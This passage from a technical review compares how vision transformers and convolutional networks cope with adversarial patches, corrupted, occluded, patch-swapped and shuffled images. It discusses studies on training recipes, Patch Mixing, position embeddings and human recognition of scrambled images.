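If adversarial patches succeed by capturing attention, limiting how much attention one patch can receive should help. Gu and colleagues did this by dividing the attention scores by a temperature *T* greater than 1 before the softmax:

$$a_{ij} = \frac{\exp(s_{ij}/T)}{\sum_m \exp(s_{im}/T)}$$

where s_ij is the score of token *j* for token *i*. The larger *T* is, the closer the weights come to being equal. In the earlier example with three tokens, the intact patches had scores of 2 and the harmful one a score of 6, which gave it a weight of 0.96. With *T* = 4 its weight falls to 0.58, and the weighted sum improves from −19.1 to −9.4, where an undamaged image would give 5.

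Smoothing the transformer's attention made it more robust to adversarial patches at every temperature Gu and colleagues tried, and rarely reduced accuracy on clean images. It did little for Swin, which was already about as robust as the convolutional networks. They suggest that an adversarial patch is less able to draw Swin's attention to itself because each layer compares only patches within a local window.

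The same example shows a possible drawback of smoothing. When the dirty patch had a score of −2, the model almost ignored it, with a weight of 0.009 and a sum of 4.77. With *T* = 4, the weight rises to 0.16 and the sum drops to 1.1. Smoothing lowers high weights and raises low ones, so it could make a transformer worse at discounting mud or noise. Gu and colleagues report its effect on clean images and adversarial patches, but not on natural corruption.

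### How much of the gap comes from training?

In early comparisons on images corrupted all over, transformers had a large lead. Naseer and colleagues reported a mean corruption error on ImageNet-C (lower is better) of 54.6 for DeiT-S and 76.7 for ResNet-50. However, DeiT-S was trained with heavy augmentation and ResNet-50 with none. A ResNet-50 trained with AugMix, which blends several randomly altered versions of each training image, scored 65.3. Augmentation alone therefore closed about half of the 22-point gap, even though DeiT uses a different augmentation from AugMix.

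When Naseer and colleagues trained both architectures on Stylized ImageNet without augmentation, the order reversed, with scores of 77.3 for ResNet-50 and 84.0 for DeiT-S. This DeiT-S classified only 52.5% of clean ImageNet images correctly, so its score may reflect general weakness as much as sensitivity to corruption. DeiT trained on these stylised images still kept its lead over ResNet-50 when patches were missing, so tolerance of missing patches seems to come more directly from the architecture than tolerance of noise and blur does.

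Bai and colleagues tried to separate architecture from training. They trained DeiT-S and ResNet-50 for 100 epochs (passes through the training data), which gave almost equal clean accuracy, and then changed ResNet-50's recipe step by step:

| Model and recipe | Clean accuracy (%) | ImageNet-C error |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, standard recipe | 76.9 | 57.9 |
| ResNet-50, DeiT's recipe | 76.3 | 55.6 |
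| ResNet-50, best recipe found | 75.7 | 52.3 |
| DeiT-S | 76.8 | 48.0 |

The errors are on a different scale from Naseer and colleagues', so they can be compared only within each study. Bai and colleagues conclude that self-attention, not the training recipe, is the main reason for the gap. Their ImageNet-C figures support this less clearly, since the best recipe closed 5.6 points of the 9.9-point gap. The conclusion holds better for ImageNet-A, where the best recipe closed only about a third of the gap.

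Distillation trains one model to imitate another's outputs. In one experiment, a ResNet-50 distilled from DeiT-S had an error of 54.2, while a DeiT-S distilled from ResNet-50 had an error of 49.3. Each student model's error was near the usual level for its own architecture, which suggests that some of the difference between the architectures is hard to remove through training.

Training both models with the same recipe can put one at a disadvantage. The best recipe for ResNet-50 kept its traditional optimiser, stochastic gradient descent, and switching to DeiT's optimiser, AdamW, raised the error from 56.9 to 59.3. A ResNet trained exactly like a DeiT, including those in Gu and colleagues' matched pairs, may therefore perform below its potential. Pinto and colleagues argue that Bai and colleagues' experiment instead put DeiT at a disadvantage. To match ResNet-50's schedule, the experiment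 cut DeiT's training from 300 epochs to 100 and dropped several of its regularisation techniques, which made DeiT considerably less accurate.

Bai and colleagues found that, after 300 epochs of training, ResNet-50 had an error of 50.3 on corrupted images and DeiT-S had 42.8, but DeiT-S was also 1.8 points more accurate on clean images. ResNet-101, which has twice as many parameters as DeiT-S and is slightly more accurate on clean images, had an error of 45.8. The transformer's lead was therefore about three points at similar clean accuracy.

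Pinto and colleagues gave each model the training recipe that suits it best. This helps practitioners choose a model, but it can't isolate the effect of the architecture. They found no clear winner between modern convolutional networks and transformers. On ImageNet-A, the base ConvNeXt scored 52.6%, the base Swin 49.7% and ViT-B/16 24.2%. They did not test ImageNet-C, so their results concern difficult photographs and changes of style more than noise or blur.

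They also found that how the test images are prepared can matter more than the architecture. BiT-R50x1, a ResNet pre-trained on a larger dataset, scored 11.0% on ImageNet-A with standard resizing and cropping, and 26.9% with the preparation recommended for that model. That moved it from far below ViT-B/16 to slightly above it.

Recent work has not settled the dispute. *In Transformer We Trust?* (2026) attributes many early claims to unfair comparisons between large, heavily pre-trained transformers and smaller convolutional networks. *On the Domain Robustness of Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2025) compares versions of CLIP, a model that learns from images and their captions, all trained by OpenAI on the same data. The transformer versions were much more robust than the ResNet versions, but they were also much more accurate on clean images, so their robustness may largely reflect being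 better models overall. It also remains common to train the two architectures with different recipes. *Suppress and Diversify* (2026), a study of robustness to corruption, trains its convolutional networks with standard recipes from the PyTorch software library and its vision transformer with the DeiT recipe.

### Which part of the architecture?

Transformers differ from ResNets in more than attention. *Can CNNs Be More Robust Than Transformers?* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2022), a follow-up to Bai and colleagues' study, tested some of the other differences and reached a different conclusion. Wang and colleagues used the 300-epoch DeiT recipe for all their main models and kept computation close to that of DeiT-S. They started from four modernised ResNets, which matched DeiT-S on clean images but had ImageNet-C errors between 47.7 and 50.1, compared with 42.8 for DeiT-S.

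They then replaced the first layers of each network with a transformer's first step, which cuts the image into separate patches of 16 by 16 pixels. This change alone lowered the errors to between 42.5 and 44.3, but it also lowered clean accuracy by one to two points. Patch size mattered, because patches of 4 by 4 pixels brought no consistent improvement. Wang and colleagues also enlarged the filters from 3 by 3 to 7 by 7 or 11 by 11, and removed some of the normalisation layers and non-linear functions. With all the changes together, the four networks, none of which uses attention, had errors between 40.9 and 42.3, all slightly better than DeiT-S. They also recovered most of the lost clean accuracy.

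A network can therefore match a transformer's robustness on ImageNet-C without self-attention. Gu and colleagues' explanation could still be right, because ImageNet-C corrupts the whole image and leaves no clean patches for attention to favour. In their experiment, the transformer's relative advantage was small when the whole image was corrupted and largest when about half the patches were clean. If their explanation is right, Wang and colleagues' networks should fall behind DeiT-S again when only some patches are corrupted. If the networks keep up, the transformer's advantage probably comes from how it divides the image into patches or from its other design choices.

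## What happens when patches are swapped for pieces of other images

A branch or a parked van in front of the target adds another object to the image, unlike blank squares or noise. Lee and colleagues imitated this kind of obstruction by replacing patches of ImageNet validation images with patches from other images. They again compared the closely matched tiny (T) and small (S) versions of Swin and ConvNeXt.

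Swin was more accurate on these images, and its lead grew with the share of patches replaced. Lee and colleagues call the ability to ignore out-of-context patches "patch selectivity". They describe Swin's advantage as incontrovertible, unlike the inconclusive results of Pinto and colleagues. However, the test becomes ambiguous when many patches are replaced. Only the original image's class counts as correct, but once half the patches come from a second photograph, little in the picture shows which photograph is the original. Even a perfect model would often have to guess between the two classes.

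### Patch Mixing and CutMix

Lee and colleagues then asked whether a convolutional network can acquire patch selectivity through training. Their augmentation, Patch Mixing, combines two training images x_A and x_B with the labels y_A and y_B:

$$\tilde{x} = (1-M)\odot x_A + M\odot x_B, \qquad \tilde{y} = (1-r)\,y_A + r\,y_B$$

The mask *M* is 1 in the squares to be replaced and 0 elsewhere, ⊙ multiplies pixel by pixel, and *r* is the share of squares replaced. The grid has 7 by 7 squares, each 32 pixels wide, so one square covers four of a standard ViT's patches. If 10 of the 49 squares in a photograph of a dog come from a photograph of a car, *r* is 10/49, and the target is about 0.80 for dog and 0.20 for car. Label smoothing, at a typical strength of 0.1, then moves a little of this weight to the other classes, leaving about 0.72 for dog and 0.18 for car.

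Patch Mixing adapts an earlier method by Cascante-Bonilla and colleagues, which used a 4 by 4 grid. Lee and colleagues found that a finer grid worked better for modern convolutional networks. They also switched off random erasing, because combining it with Patch Mixing removed too much of the image and lowered accuracy. During training, they chose with equal probability among Patch Mixing, CutMix and Mixup, which averages two whole images pixel by pixel.

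CutMix mixes the labels in the same way but pastes a single rectangle. Ten squares of 32 by 32 pixels have the same area as one square about 101 pixels wide, but about three times as much border if they don't touch. Patch Mixing therefore creates more places where unrelated content meets and scatters the remaining parts of the dog over the frame.

Both methods set the label by the size of the pasted area, regardless of what it shows. *TokenMix* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2022) criticises CutMix for this because the pasted piece may contain only background. Ten squares of empty sky from the car photograph would still make the label 20% car.

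The mixed label also means that training doesn't strictly reward ignoring the inserted squares. The loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match the label, so the model has to detect the car and give it a fifth of the probability. This trains it to separate two sources of evidence and weigh them by area, which is enough for the swapping test, where the dog only has to rank above the car.

### Did selectivity change?

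After this training, ConvNeXt was about as accurate as the standard Swin on images with swapped patches, while Swin improved little. A model can be right even when the inserted patches influence its prediction, so Lee and colleagues also measured which parts of the image the prediction depended on.

They used c-RISE, a modified version of an explanation method called RISE. RISE covers random parts of an image thousands of times and rates each pixel by the scores the model gives when that pixel is visible. In c-RISE the importance of pixel λ is

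$$S(\lambda) \approx \frac{1}{\mathbb{E}[B]\,N_B}\sum_{i=1}^{N_B}\left[f(x\odot B_i)-f'(x\odot B_i)\right]B_i(\lambda)$$

where B_i is one of N_B random masks, *f* is the model, and *f′* is the same model with the weights of its last layer multiplied by −1. The subtraction is meant to leave only the evidence for the class in question, since an inserted object may itself belong to an ImageNet class. Patch selectivity is then the importance that falls on the original patches:

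$$\mathcal{P} = \frac{1}{N}\sum S\odot(1-M)$$

The published figures give the reverse, the importance that falls on the inserted patches, so lower is better. With Patch Mixing, the figure on a 7 by 7 grid fell from 0.0201 to 0.0194 for ConvNeXt-T and rose from 0.0196 to 0.0197 for Swin-T. On a 14 by 14 grid, it fell from 0.0198 to 0.0196 for ConvNeXt-T and rose from 0.0197 to 0.0198 for Swin-T.

These differences are tiny. The best and worst values on the coarser grid are less than 4% apart, were measured on 500 images, and have no margins of error. ConvNeXt improved in 17 of the 20 classes examined, so the change is probably not just chance. But c-RISE works by covering parts of the image, and Jain and colleagues showed that networks differ in how they react to covered pixels. The accuracy curves are better evidence for patch selectivity than these scores.

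### Three sets of occluded objects

Square patches from another photograph only crudely imitate an object blocking the view, so Lee and colleagues tested their models on three sets of more natural occlusions.

The Superimposed Masked Dataset (SMD) consists of ImageNet validation images with cut-out objects pasted onto them, such as drones, popcorn and skateboards. None of these objects belongs to an ImageNet class. Each image contains several copies of one object, which together cover about 10%, 20% or 30% of the image.

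The Realistic Occlusion Dataset (ROD) consists of real photographs of more than 40 household objects from 16 classes. Each object stands on a table while a red or blue block or piece of cardboard moves across the view in 12 steps.

The third set is the occlusion part of the Naturalistic Variation Object Dataset (NVD), a computer-rendered dataset from *Finding Differences Between Transformers and ConvNets Using Counterfactual Simulation Testing* (Ruiz, Bargal and colleagues, 2022). It shows 92 object models in a kitchen under 27 kinds of lighting. A stone bookend, a red die or a green L-shaped block passes between the camera and the object.

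The table gives accuracy in per cent. For ImageNet and SMD, the model's top prediction must be correct, while for NVD and ROD the correct class only has to be among its top five.

| Model | Training | ImageNet | SMD | NVD | ROD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-T | standard | 82.1 | 47.6 | 25.4 | 40.4 |
| ConvNeXt-T | Patch Mixing | 82.1 | 48.9 | 26.1 | 42.6 |
| ConvNeXt-S | standard | 83.1 | 49.4 | 21.9 | 48.4 |
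| ConvNeXt-S | Patch Mixing | 83.2 | 50.1 | 25.8 | 48.4 |
| Swin-T | standard | 81.2 | 56.5 | 18.4 | 41.9 |
| Swin-T | Patch Mixing | 81.3 | 57.2 | 18.9 | 40.2 |
| Swin-S | standard | 83.2 | 60.4 | 20.5 | 44.3 |
| Swin-S | Patch Mixing | 82.9 | 60.2 | 18.2 | 48.2 |

ConvNeXt improved in five of its six occlusion results and stayed level in the sixth, with an average gain of about 1.5 points and no loss of clean accuracy. Swin's average change was close to zero because large gains and losses cancelled out. Swin-S gained 3.9 points on ROD and lost 2.3 on NVD, while Swin-T lost 1.7 on ROD. Swin-S's gain on ROD was as large as ConvNeXt's best, so "barely changes" describes Swin-T better than Swin-S.

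Some of these changes may be noise. With 40 objects and 12 positions, ROD has only about 480 occluded images, so ConvNeXt-T's gain of 2.2 points is about eleven photographs. A model's results on photographs of the same object also tend to be correlated.

On SMD, which is larger, standard Swin-T leads standard ConvNeXt-T by 8.9 points, and training ConvNeXt-T with Patch Mixing closes only 1.3 of them. With 30% of the image covered, it closes 1.5 of 11.3 points. The same training had brought ConvNeXt level with Swin on swapped squares, the kind of damage used in training. Most of that improvement did not carry over to pasted objects with irregular outlines.

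The table also weakens the claim that better patch selectivity leads to better results under natural occlusion. Among the standard models, Swin is more selective than ConvNeXt in both sizes. Swin does better on SMD in both sizes and on ROD in the tiny size, but ConvNeXt does better in the other three comparisons.

ConvNeXt's lead on NVD is weak evidence about occlusion, because ConvNeXt handles rendered images better in general. Ruiz and colleagues corrected for this by counting only the objects a model recognises in clear view and computing the share it still recognises behind the occluder. A model that recognises 600 objects in clear view and 450 of them behind the die scores 75%, regardless of how many it missed in clear view. By this measure the two architectures were close, with Swin slightly ahead for many positions and ahead at every size when the occluder stood directly in front.

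When Lee and colleagues ran this kind of comparison on their own models, Patch Mixing helped ConvNeXt but made both sizes of Swin much worse, wherever the occluder was. This is hard to reconcile with their summary that transformers neither improve nor degrade.

### Do transformers already have this ability?

Lee and colleagues conclude that Patch Mixing gives convolutional networks an ability that transformers have by nature. The asymmetry fits this conclusion but could have other explanations.

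One possible explanation is that Swin learned the ability from CutMix. The standard Swin-T reaches 81.2% on ImageNet, the same accuracy Liu and colleagues list for it with CutMix. ConvNeXt's standard recipe also includes CutMix, so CutMix alone can't explain why only ConvNeXt had room to improve, but a transformer may learn more from the same pasted rectangles. Finding out whether Swin's ability is learned or built into its architecture would require training both models without any image mixing and repeating the swapping test. The switch from standard training to Patch Mixing also removed random erasing, which covers a solid region much as the blocks in NVD and ROD do, and this could account for some of Swin's losses on those sets.

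Swin also does not fit Lee and colleagues' explanation well. They stress that self-attention can relate distant parts of an image from the first layer onwards, which is true of a plain ViT, but Swin's early layers compare patches only within small windows.

King, Aminoff and Leeds (2026), in *Impact of color in computer and human-based object recognition under occlusion*, give another reason not to treat Swin as typical. They drew lines over half of each picture, using black, a colour from the object or a colour from the surrounding scene. ViT and another transformer, MaxViT, did worst with scene colours, as did the human participants, although the differences were small. Swin and the older convolutional networks did worst with black lines. The set has only 80 images, so this is weak evidence at most.

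There is direct evidence that plain transformers can still gain from mixing. Liu and colleagues trained DeiT-S and ResNet-50 with three ways of choosing the pasted area, keeping CutMix's area-based labels. Replacing the single rectangle with randomly scattered patches raised DeiT-S's accuracy on clean ImageNet images from 79.8% to 80.6% but lowered ResNet-50's from 79.3% to 78.3%. Scattered blocks of several patches improved both models over the single rectangle, to 80.6% for DeiT-S and 79.7% for ResNet-50.

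TokenMix pastes blocks from one image into another and uses a second, already trained network to set the labels according to what the pasted regions show. With 80% of the patches blanked out, DeiT-S was about ten points more accurate when trained with TokenMix than with CutMix. The new labels may account for part of this gain. *TransMix* (2021), which weights the mixed labels by the transformer's own attention, also made DeiT-S more accurate at every level of patch dropping, with the largest gain when over 70% of the image was missing. *MixPro* (2023) reports a further improvement over TransMix at all levels.

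These tests used blank patches, so they don't measure patch selectivity directly. They show that DeiT can become considerably more robust to missing content than its standard training makes it, even though that training includes CutMix. Swin seems to have less to gain, since TokenMix raised its clean accuracy by 0.4 points, compared with 1.0 for DeiT-S. The finding that mixing adds little may therefore apply to Swin but not to transformers in general.

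### Real and heavy occlusion

Kassaw, Luzi and colleagues (2024), in *Are Deep Learning Models Robust to Partial Object Occlusion in Visual Recognition Tasks?*, tested a wider range of models on objects that other things really do hide. They cropped 88,000 images in 23 classes from videos and fine-tuned each model on unoccluded images only. For comparison, they also added artificial occluders to clear images. These are some of the accuracies, in per cent:

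| Model | No occlusion | Real, up to 50% hidden | Real, over 50% hidden | Pasted objects, up to 50% | Black boxes, up to 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 79.3 | 65.1 | 46.8 | 58.7 | 75.5 |
| ResNeXt-50 | 81.1 | 66.5 | 49.6 | 66.6 | 77.7 |
| ViT-B | 80.0 | 65.9 | 47.7 | 37.6 | 36.7 |
| DeiT-B | 86.2 | 72.9 | 57.4 | 84.2 | 86.2 |
| Swin-B | 89.1 | 75.1 | 59.4 | 85.5 | 88.2 |

DeiT and Swin did best under real occlusion, but they were also best without it. Every model lost about 30 points when more than half of the object was hidden. Kassaw and colleagues conclude that none of the models has an advantage specific to occlusion, and that better recognition of fully visible objects brings better recognition of partly hidden ones. DeiT-B and Swin-B have over three times as many parameters as ResNet-50, which favours the transformers, and the comparison includes no ConvNeXt.

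ViT-B and DeiT-B differ mainly in training, yet pasted objects lowered ViT-B's score by more than 40 points and DeiT-B's by only two. A foreign object can evidently disrupt a plain transformer's predictions badly. DeiT's heavy augmentation, which includes CutMix, is a plausible reason for the difference, although adding CutMix during the final fine-tuning had little effect on any model.

Human observers correctly named 80.0% of a smaller set of heavily hidden objects, compared with 77.2% for Swin-B fine-tuned with Mixup. The gap widened when Kassaw and colleagues spread the same amount of occlusion over thin lines or tiny squares, as a fence or foliage might. It was largest for occluders of 4 pixels or less, and Swin's patches are 4 pixels wide. A large occluder leaves many patches clean, but a fine mesh damages nearly every patch, so attention has almost no clean tokens to draw on.

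Fine occluders can harm convolutional networks even more. In *Occlusion Robustness of CLIP for Military Vehicle Classification* (2025), van Woerden, Burghouts and colleagues compared two versions of CLIP, a ViT-B/16 and a widened ResNet-50. Each correctly identified 34.8% of clear images of 18 vehicle types. The researchers then covered from 0% to 100% of each image in grey and scored each model by its average accuracy over all levels, as a percentage of its accuracy on clear images. With small dots imitating snow, the transformer scored 60.0% and the ResNet 38.2%. With randomly covered grid squares, the scores were 64.5% and 48.9%. But when a single grey area spread across the image from one side, they were 74.8% and 72.2%. The transformer's advantage depends on the visible parts being scattered, as they are in PatchDrop and in Lee and colleagues' swapping test, and nearly disappears when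 one large object hides one side of the target.

Grey occluders may also be too easy a test. In *OASIC*, Gijzen, Burghouts and Pelt (2026) fine-tuned a transformer pre-trained with DINOv2 to distinguish 196 car models, then covered up to 90% of each test image with grey, smoke, foliage or rubble. Foliage and rubble reduced accuracy far more than grey did over the same area. In their example images, attention stayed on the visible parts of the car when the occluder was grey, but often shifted to the occluder when it was foliage or rubble. The model seems much better at ignoring blank patches than detailed ones.

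OASIC therefore turns textured occluders grey before classifying the image. It compares each part of the picture with features from clean reference photographs, one per car model, and marks whatever doesn't match. It paints the marked pixels grey and uses the average anomaly score to estimate how much of the picture is hidden. It then chooses from a pool of classifiers, each fine-tuned on grey occlusion up to a different maximum. An image estimated to be 62% hidden would go to the classifier trained on up to 60%.

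Gijzen and colleagues summarise accuracy over all levels of occlusion by the area under the curve. On this measure, OASIC scored 23.7 points higher than a model fine-tuned on clear images and 18.5 higher than one trained on images occluded by vegetation. The detector works without a description of the occluder, but it is least accurate under heavy occlusion, when the method needs it most. Its score for separating rubble from car fell from 94.4 at 20% occlusion to 58.4 at 80%, on a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect. All the occluders were synthetic.

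Gijzen and colleagues call the robustness of transformers to occlusion "largely incidental". They attribute it mainly to pre-training and say it fails when occlusion is strong or structured. Their experiments can't establish this, because they tested only one transformer and no convolutional network. The contrast between ViT-B and DeiT-B partly supports them, because it suggests that much of the robustness comes from training. The CLIP comparison is evidence against a purely incidental effect, because the transformer did better in simulated snow than a ResNet with the same training data and clean accuracy.

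## What vision transformers still recognise in shuffled, rotated and infilled images

Blank squares, noise and pasted objects remove some of the picture, while shuffling changes only the arrangement of its patches. In a shuffled photo of a dog, every patch is still there, but the legs may be above the ears. If a model still classifies the photo as a dog, it may be robust to shuffling, or it may never have used the arrangement much. Qin and colleagues argue for the second explanation, and their training method depends on it.

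### Three ways to scramble an image

P-Shuffle cuts the image into square blocks and puts them back in random order. P-Rotate turns each block in place by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees, chosen at random, so about a quarter stay upright. P-Infill overwrites the centre of the image with patches from the area around it. In an image of 384 by 384 pixels with a replace rate of 0.25, it overwrites the central 12 by 12 square, which is 144 of the 576 patches, using the 432 around it.

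Qin and colleagues normally make the block size a multiple of the model's patch size, so a 32-by-32-pixel block contains four whole patches. Shuffling moves these four together. Rotation also changes the order of the pixels inside each patch, so the linear projection produces a different token.

Each transformation leaves different cues. P-Rotate preserves the coarse layout, such as blue at the top and green at the bottom. P-Infill leaves the outer frame intact, including any part of the object that extends into it. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) divided 800 ImageNet images into 36 blocks each and measured what survived shuffling and rotation. On a scale where the intact image scores 1, edge structure scored 0.18 after shuffling and 0.29 after rotation, while fine texture stayed at 1.00 after both. Some shape therefore remains,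 and a block can still contain a whole eye or wheel.

### How accurate ordinary models remain

In their first experiment, Qin and colleagues gave scrambled images to ordinary ViTs, pre-trained on the 14 million images of ImageNet-21k and fine-tuned on ImageNet. They counted an answer as correct if it matched the class of the original image. Under all three transformations, accuracy was far above the 0.1% expected from guessing. For shuffling, they also tested a large ResNet that is equally accurate on intact images (all figures in per cent):

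| Model | Intact | 32-pixel blocks | 24-pixel blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 84.1 | 57.8 | 32.9 |
| BiT-ResNet101-3 | 84.0 | 24.6 | 9.2 |

They call ViTs "surprisingly insensitive" to such changes. That is fair if ViTs are compared with guessing or with the ResNet, but shuffling the larger blocks still lowered ViT-B/16's accuracy by 26 points.

Qin and colleagues suggest that the transformer's high accuracy comes partly from its non-overlapping patches. Blocks of 24 pixels cut through the model's 16-pixel patches, but the table isn't enough to confirm this explanation because those blocks are also smaller than the 32-pixel ones. An image of 384 by 384 pixels contains 256 of the smaller blocks and 144 of the larger ones. When the blocks shrank, the ResNet lost 63% of its remaining accuracy even though it has no patch grid to misalign, while ViT-B/16 lost 43%.

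Naseer and colleagues provide better evidence that alignment matters. When they shuffled images on grids of various sizes, DeiT models kept more of their accuracy than convolutional networks did. For transformers that use a 14 by 14 grid of patches, accuracy peaked when the shuffling used the same grid. If only the size of the pieces mattered, accuracy should fall as they get smaller.

A likely reason is that shuffling creates false edges wherever two unrelated blocks meet. If the blocks line up with the patches, no token contains one of these edges, whereas a ResNet's filters cross them from the first layer. Part of the transformer's lead on shuffled images may therefore come from avoiding these edges, and that part would be weak evidence of which cues it uses.

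In tests by Naseer and colleagues, transformers relied less on texture than convolutional networks of similar size, yet they did better on shuffled images. If texture alone explained the results, the convolutional networks should have done better, so tolerance of shuffling is not clear evidence that a model relies on texture.

### What the position embeddings contribute

Naseer and colleagues ran their shuffling test to find out whether transformers do so well in PatchDrop because position information helps later layers fill in what is missing. A DeiT without position encoding still classified images reasonably well and, as its design implies, shuffling affected it less. They concluded that position encoding is not crucial for correct classification, and attributed the tolerance of shuffling to attention weights that adapt to the content.

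More recent experiments show a much stronger dependence on position. Mannes, Maturi and colleagues (2026), in *How Vision Transformers Represent Position*, randomly reassigned the position embeddings of trained models, which is equivalent to shuffling single 16-pixel patches. Accuracy fell from 81.2% to 28.5% for a standard ViT-B, and from 84.6% to 32.1% for DeiT-III, a later version of DeiT. Setting the embeddings to zero reduced accuracy further for these two models, to 24.9% and 23.5%. The two studies can both be right, because a model may be able to learn without position information but still come to depend on it when training provides it.

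Transformers with rotary position encoding, which rotates the queries and keys in every layer by angles set by the patch's row and column, also depend on patch positions. When Mannes and colleagues shuffled the positions in one such model, its accuracy fell from 84.6% to about 34%.

They also altered position information inside the models that use position embeddings. With a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's internal vectors down into separate features, they found about 20 features, out of 3,840, that encode a patch's row or column. Moving these features between patches of the same image scrambles the model's information about position without changing any pixels. As a control, they took the features from the same position in another image, which lowered accuracy by at most 0.7 points in the three models they tested. Moving the features between patches lowered it by 24 to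 31 points more than that, changing one prediction from coffee pot to water jug and another from chiton, a mollusc, to velvet.

Ordinary vision transformers thus rely heavily on the arrangement of patches. But 28.5% accuracy is still nearly 300 times that of guessing, so they can classify many images without that arrangement.

### Training only on scrambled images

In a second experiment, Qin and colleagues tested how much a model can learn from the cues that survive scrambling. They trained ViT-B/16 entirely on scrambled images with their original labels, kept every other setting the same, and tested it on normal images. The model trained on shuffled images scored 79.1% on ImageNet, about 5 points below the ordinary ViT-B/16. On the artistic renditions of ImageNet-R, it scored about 17 points lower, a loss of close to half the ordinary model's accuracy. Models trained on rotated or infilled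 images also had small losses on ImageNet and much larger ones on the robustness benchmarks.

Qin and colleagues also gave these models the cue-conflict test, which Geirhos and colleagues introduced in 2018. Each test image combines the shape of one class with the texture of another, for example a cat with an elephant's skin. Texture bias is the percentage of texture answers among answers that match either the shape or the texture. The models trained on scrambled images had a texture bias 4.9 to 31.1 percentage points higher than that of the ordinary ViT-B/16. They had learned to rely more on texture, and how much more depended strongly on how the training images were scrambled.

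Burgert and colleagues point out that the test's "textures" also carry colour and pieces of local shape, such as contours, and that they fill the background as well as the object, so the texture class takes up more of the image. A model that recognises small parts wherever they appear could therefore score as texture-biased. Shuffled blocks preserve both small parts and texture, so the higher scores don't show which of the two the models learned to use.

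*Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) measured how well 86 pre-trained networks process the configuration of a whole object. Neither ImageNet accuracy nor a preference for shape over texture fully explained the differences between networks, which is another reason to treat texture bias and insensitivity to arrangement as separate properties.

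### The argument for non-robust features

Qin and colleagues conclude from the two experiments that ViTs rely heavily on features that are useful but non-robust. They reason that ordinary ViTs must be using cues that mean little to people, because these models recognise scrambled images that people can't. The cues are useful, because a model trained only on them scores 79.1% on ImageNet, but non-robust, because the same model does badly on ImageNet-R. An ordinary ViT should therefore become more robust if training discourages it from using these cues.

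#### Can people recognise the scrambled images?

Qin and colleagues ran no human study to support their claim that people usually cannot recognise the images. They give examples instead, including a set they did not hand-pick. They compare the model's 32.9% with the rate of random guessing, which they use as the figure for human performance.

Burgert and colleagues did test people, though with larger blocks. Twenty participants saw each image for a fifth of a second and chose among 16 broad categories, such as dog or bird, or answered "not clear". The images were intact, shuffled on a 3 by 3 or 6 by 6 grid, smoothed to reduce texture, or converted to greyscale. Neural networks classified the same images. The last three columns give the percentage of its intact accuracy that each kept:

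| Observer | Intact accuracy (%) | 3 by 3 shuffle | 6 by 6 shuffle | Reduced texture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.9 | 96.5 | 76.3 | 97.9 |
| ViT | 92.9 | 93.0 | 63.6 | 92.1 |
| DeiT | 93.2 | 93.8 | 73.0 | 92.6 |
| Swin | 94.5 | 92.4 | 71.3 | 90.6 |
| CLIP ViT | 93.6 | 95.9 | 75.8 | 94.9 |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 95.4 | 83.2 | 27.6 | 79.5 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 93.1 | 94.3 | 61.8 | 86.7 |
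| ConvNeXt | 93.4 | 93.8 | 60.6 | 91.0 |

People still named the right category about 74% of the time when the picture was cut into a 6 by 6 grid and shuffled, and no network kept a larger share of its accuracy than people did. The scoring was somewhat strict on the networks, which had to give the correct category more than half of the total probability. When Burgert and colleagues counted each network's top answer instead, the share of accuracy that ConvNeXtV2, a successor to ConvNeXt, kept on this grid rose from 64.7% to 74.8%, close to the human figure.

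An earlier study, *Robustness of Humans and Machines on Object Recognition with Extreme Image Transformations* (2022), also found that people did better than networks on scrambled images. People outperformed three convolutional networks on every transformation except one that flattened the colour channels. The transformations included shuffled grids, but the study tested no transformers.

These results don't refute the claim about finer scrambling. The 32-pixel blocks in the ViT test divide a 384 by 384 pixel image into 144 pieces, four times as many as in the human study, and identifying a dog's breed among 1,000 classes is harder than recognising a dog among 16. But for part of their training, Qin and colleagues shuffle 64-pixel blocks in images of this size, which gives a 6 by 6 grid, the same number of pieces as in the human study. People may therefore still be able to recognise many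 of the images that the method treats as having lost their class, at least as a broad category.

The effect of shuffling also depends on the class. Burgert and colleagues found that shuffling did unusually little harm to a ResNet-50's recognition of ImageNet classes such as corn, zebra, guacamole and stone wall. The arrangement of the pieces matters less for a stone wall than for a bicycle, so correctly classifying a shuffled wall is little evidence that a model relies on cues that mean nothing to people.

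#### Do ordinary models rely on the same cues?

A correct answer on a shuffled image shows that the remaining cues can be enough, but not that the model depends on them when the image is intact. A normal photograph of a dog shows both its fur and its outline, and a model might recognise the dog from either.

The last column of the table comes close to a test of whether the models need texture, which would require removing texture and leaving other cues in place. The four transformers kept 91% to 95% of their accuracy when smoothing reduced the texture, compared with 64% to 76% after the 6 by 6 shuffle. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that they recognise objects mainly by fine texture. However, the smoothing was fairly mild and left about half of the texture by the study's own measure, so a stronger filter might have lowered accuracy more. The result also doesn't rule out a reliance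 on small parts, which smoothing preserves.

#### What does the drop on ImageNet-R show?

In a training set of shuffled images, a block's position carries no information about the class, so learning the shape of a whole object doesn't help the model classify them. In ImageNet-R, paint or thread replaces a dog's fur, and shape is one of the main cues left. Any model that had never learned shape would be expected to do badly there, so the result supports the claim that the cues that survive shuffling are non-robust. It doesn't show how much an ordinary model relies on those cues, because an ordinary model can also learn shape during training.

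Part of the drop may reflect the model's lower overall accuracy. The 17-point loss is close to half of the original score on ImageNet-R, which leaves roughly 20%. Qin and colleagues also tested a ViT-B/16 trained on ordinary ImageNet photographs with Rand-Augment, a positive augmentation that applies randomly chosen changes. It has the same 79.1% accuracy on ImageNet and scores 23.0% on ImageNet-R, only slightly better even though it saw whole objects throughout its training. The comparison is unfair because this model was not pre-trained on the larger ImageNet-21k dataset, and such pre-training tends to improve results on ImageNet-R. A better control would be a model with the same pre-training data but intact images, stopped when it reaches 79.1%.

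### Robustness or weakness?

Naseer and colleagues list shuffled patches, along with occlusion and noise, among the disturbances that transformers handle better than convolutional networks. Qin and colleagues see the same tolerance as a warning sign. The two groups largely agree on the facts but disagree about how a model should respond to a shuffled image. A model that labels the image "dog" is robust if it still shows a dog, but doing so confidently is a mistake if the image no longer shows anything in particular.

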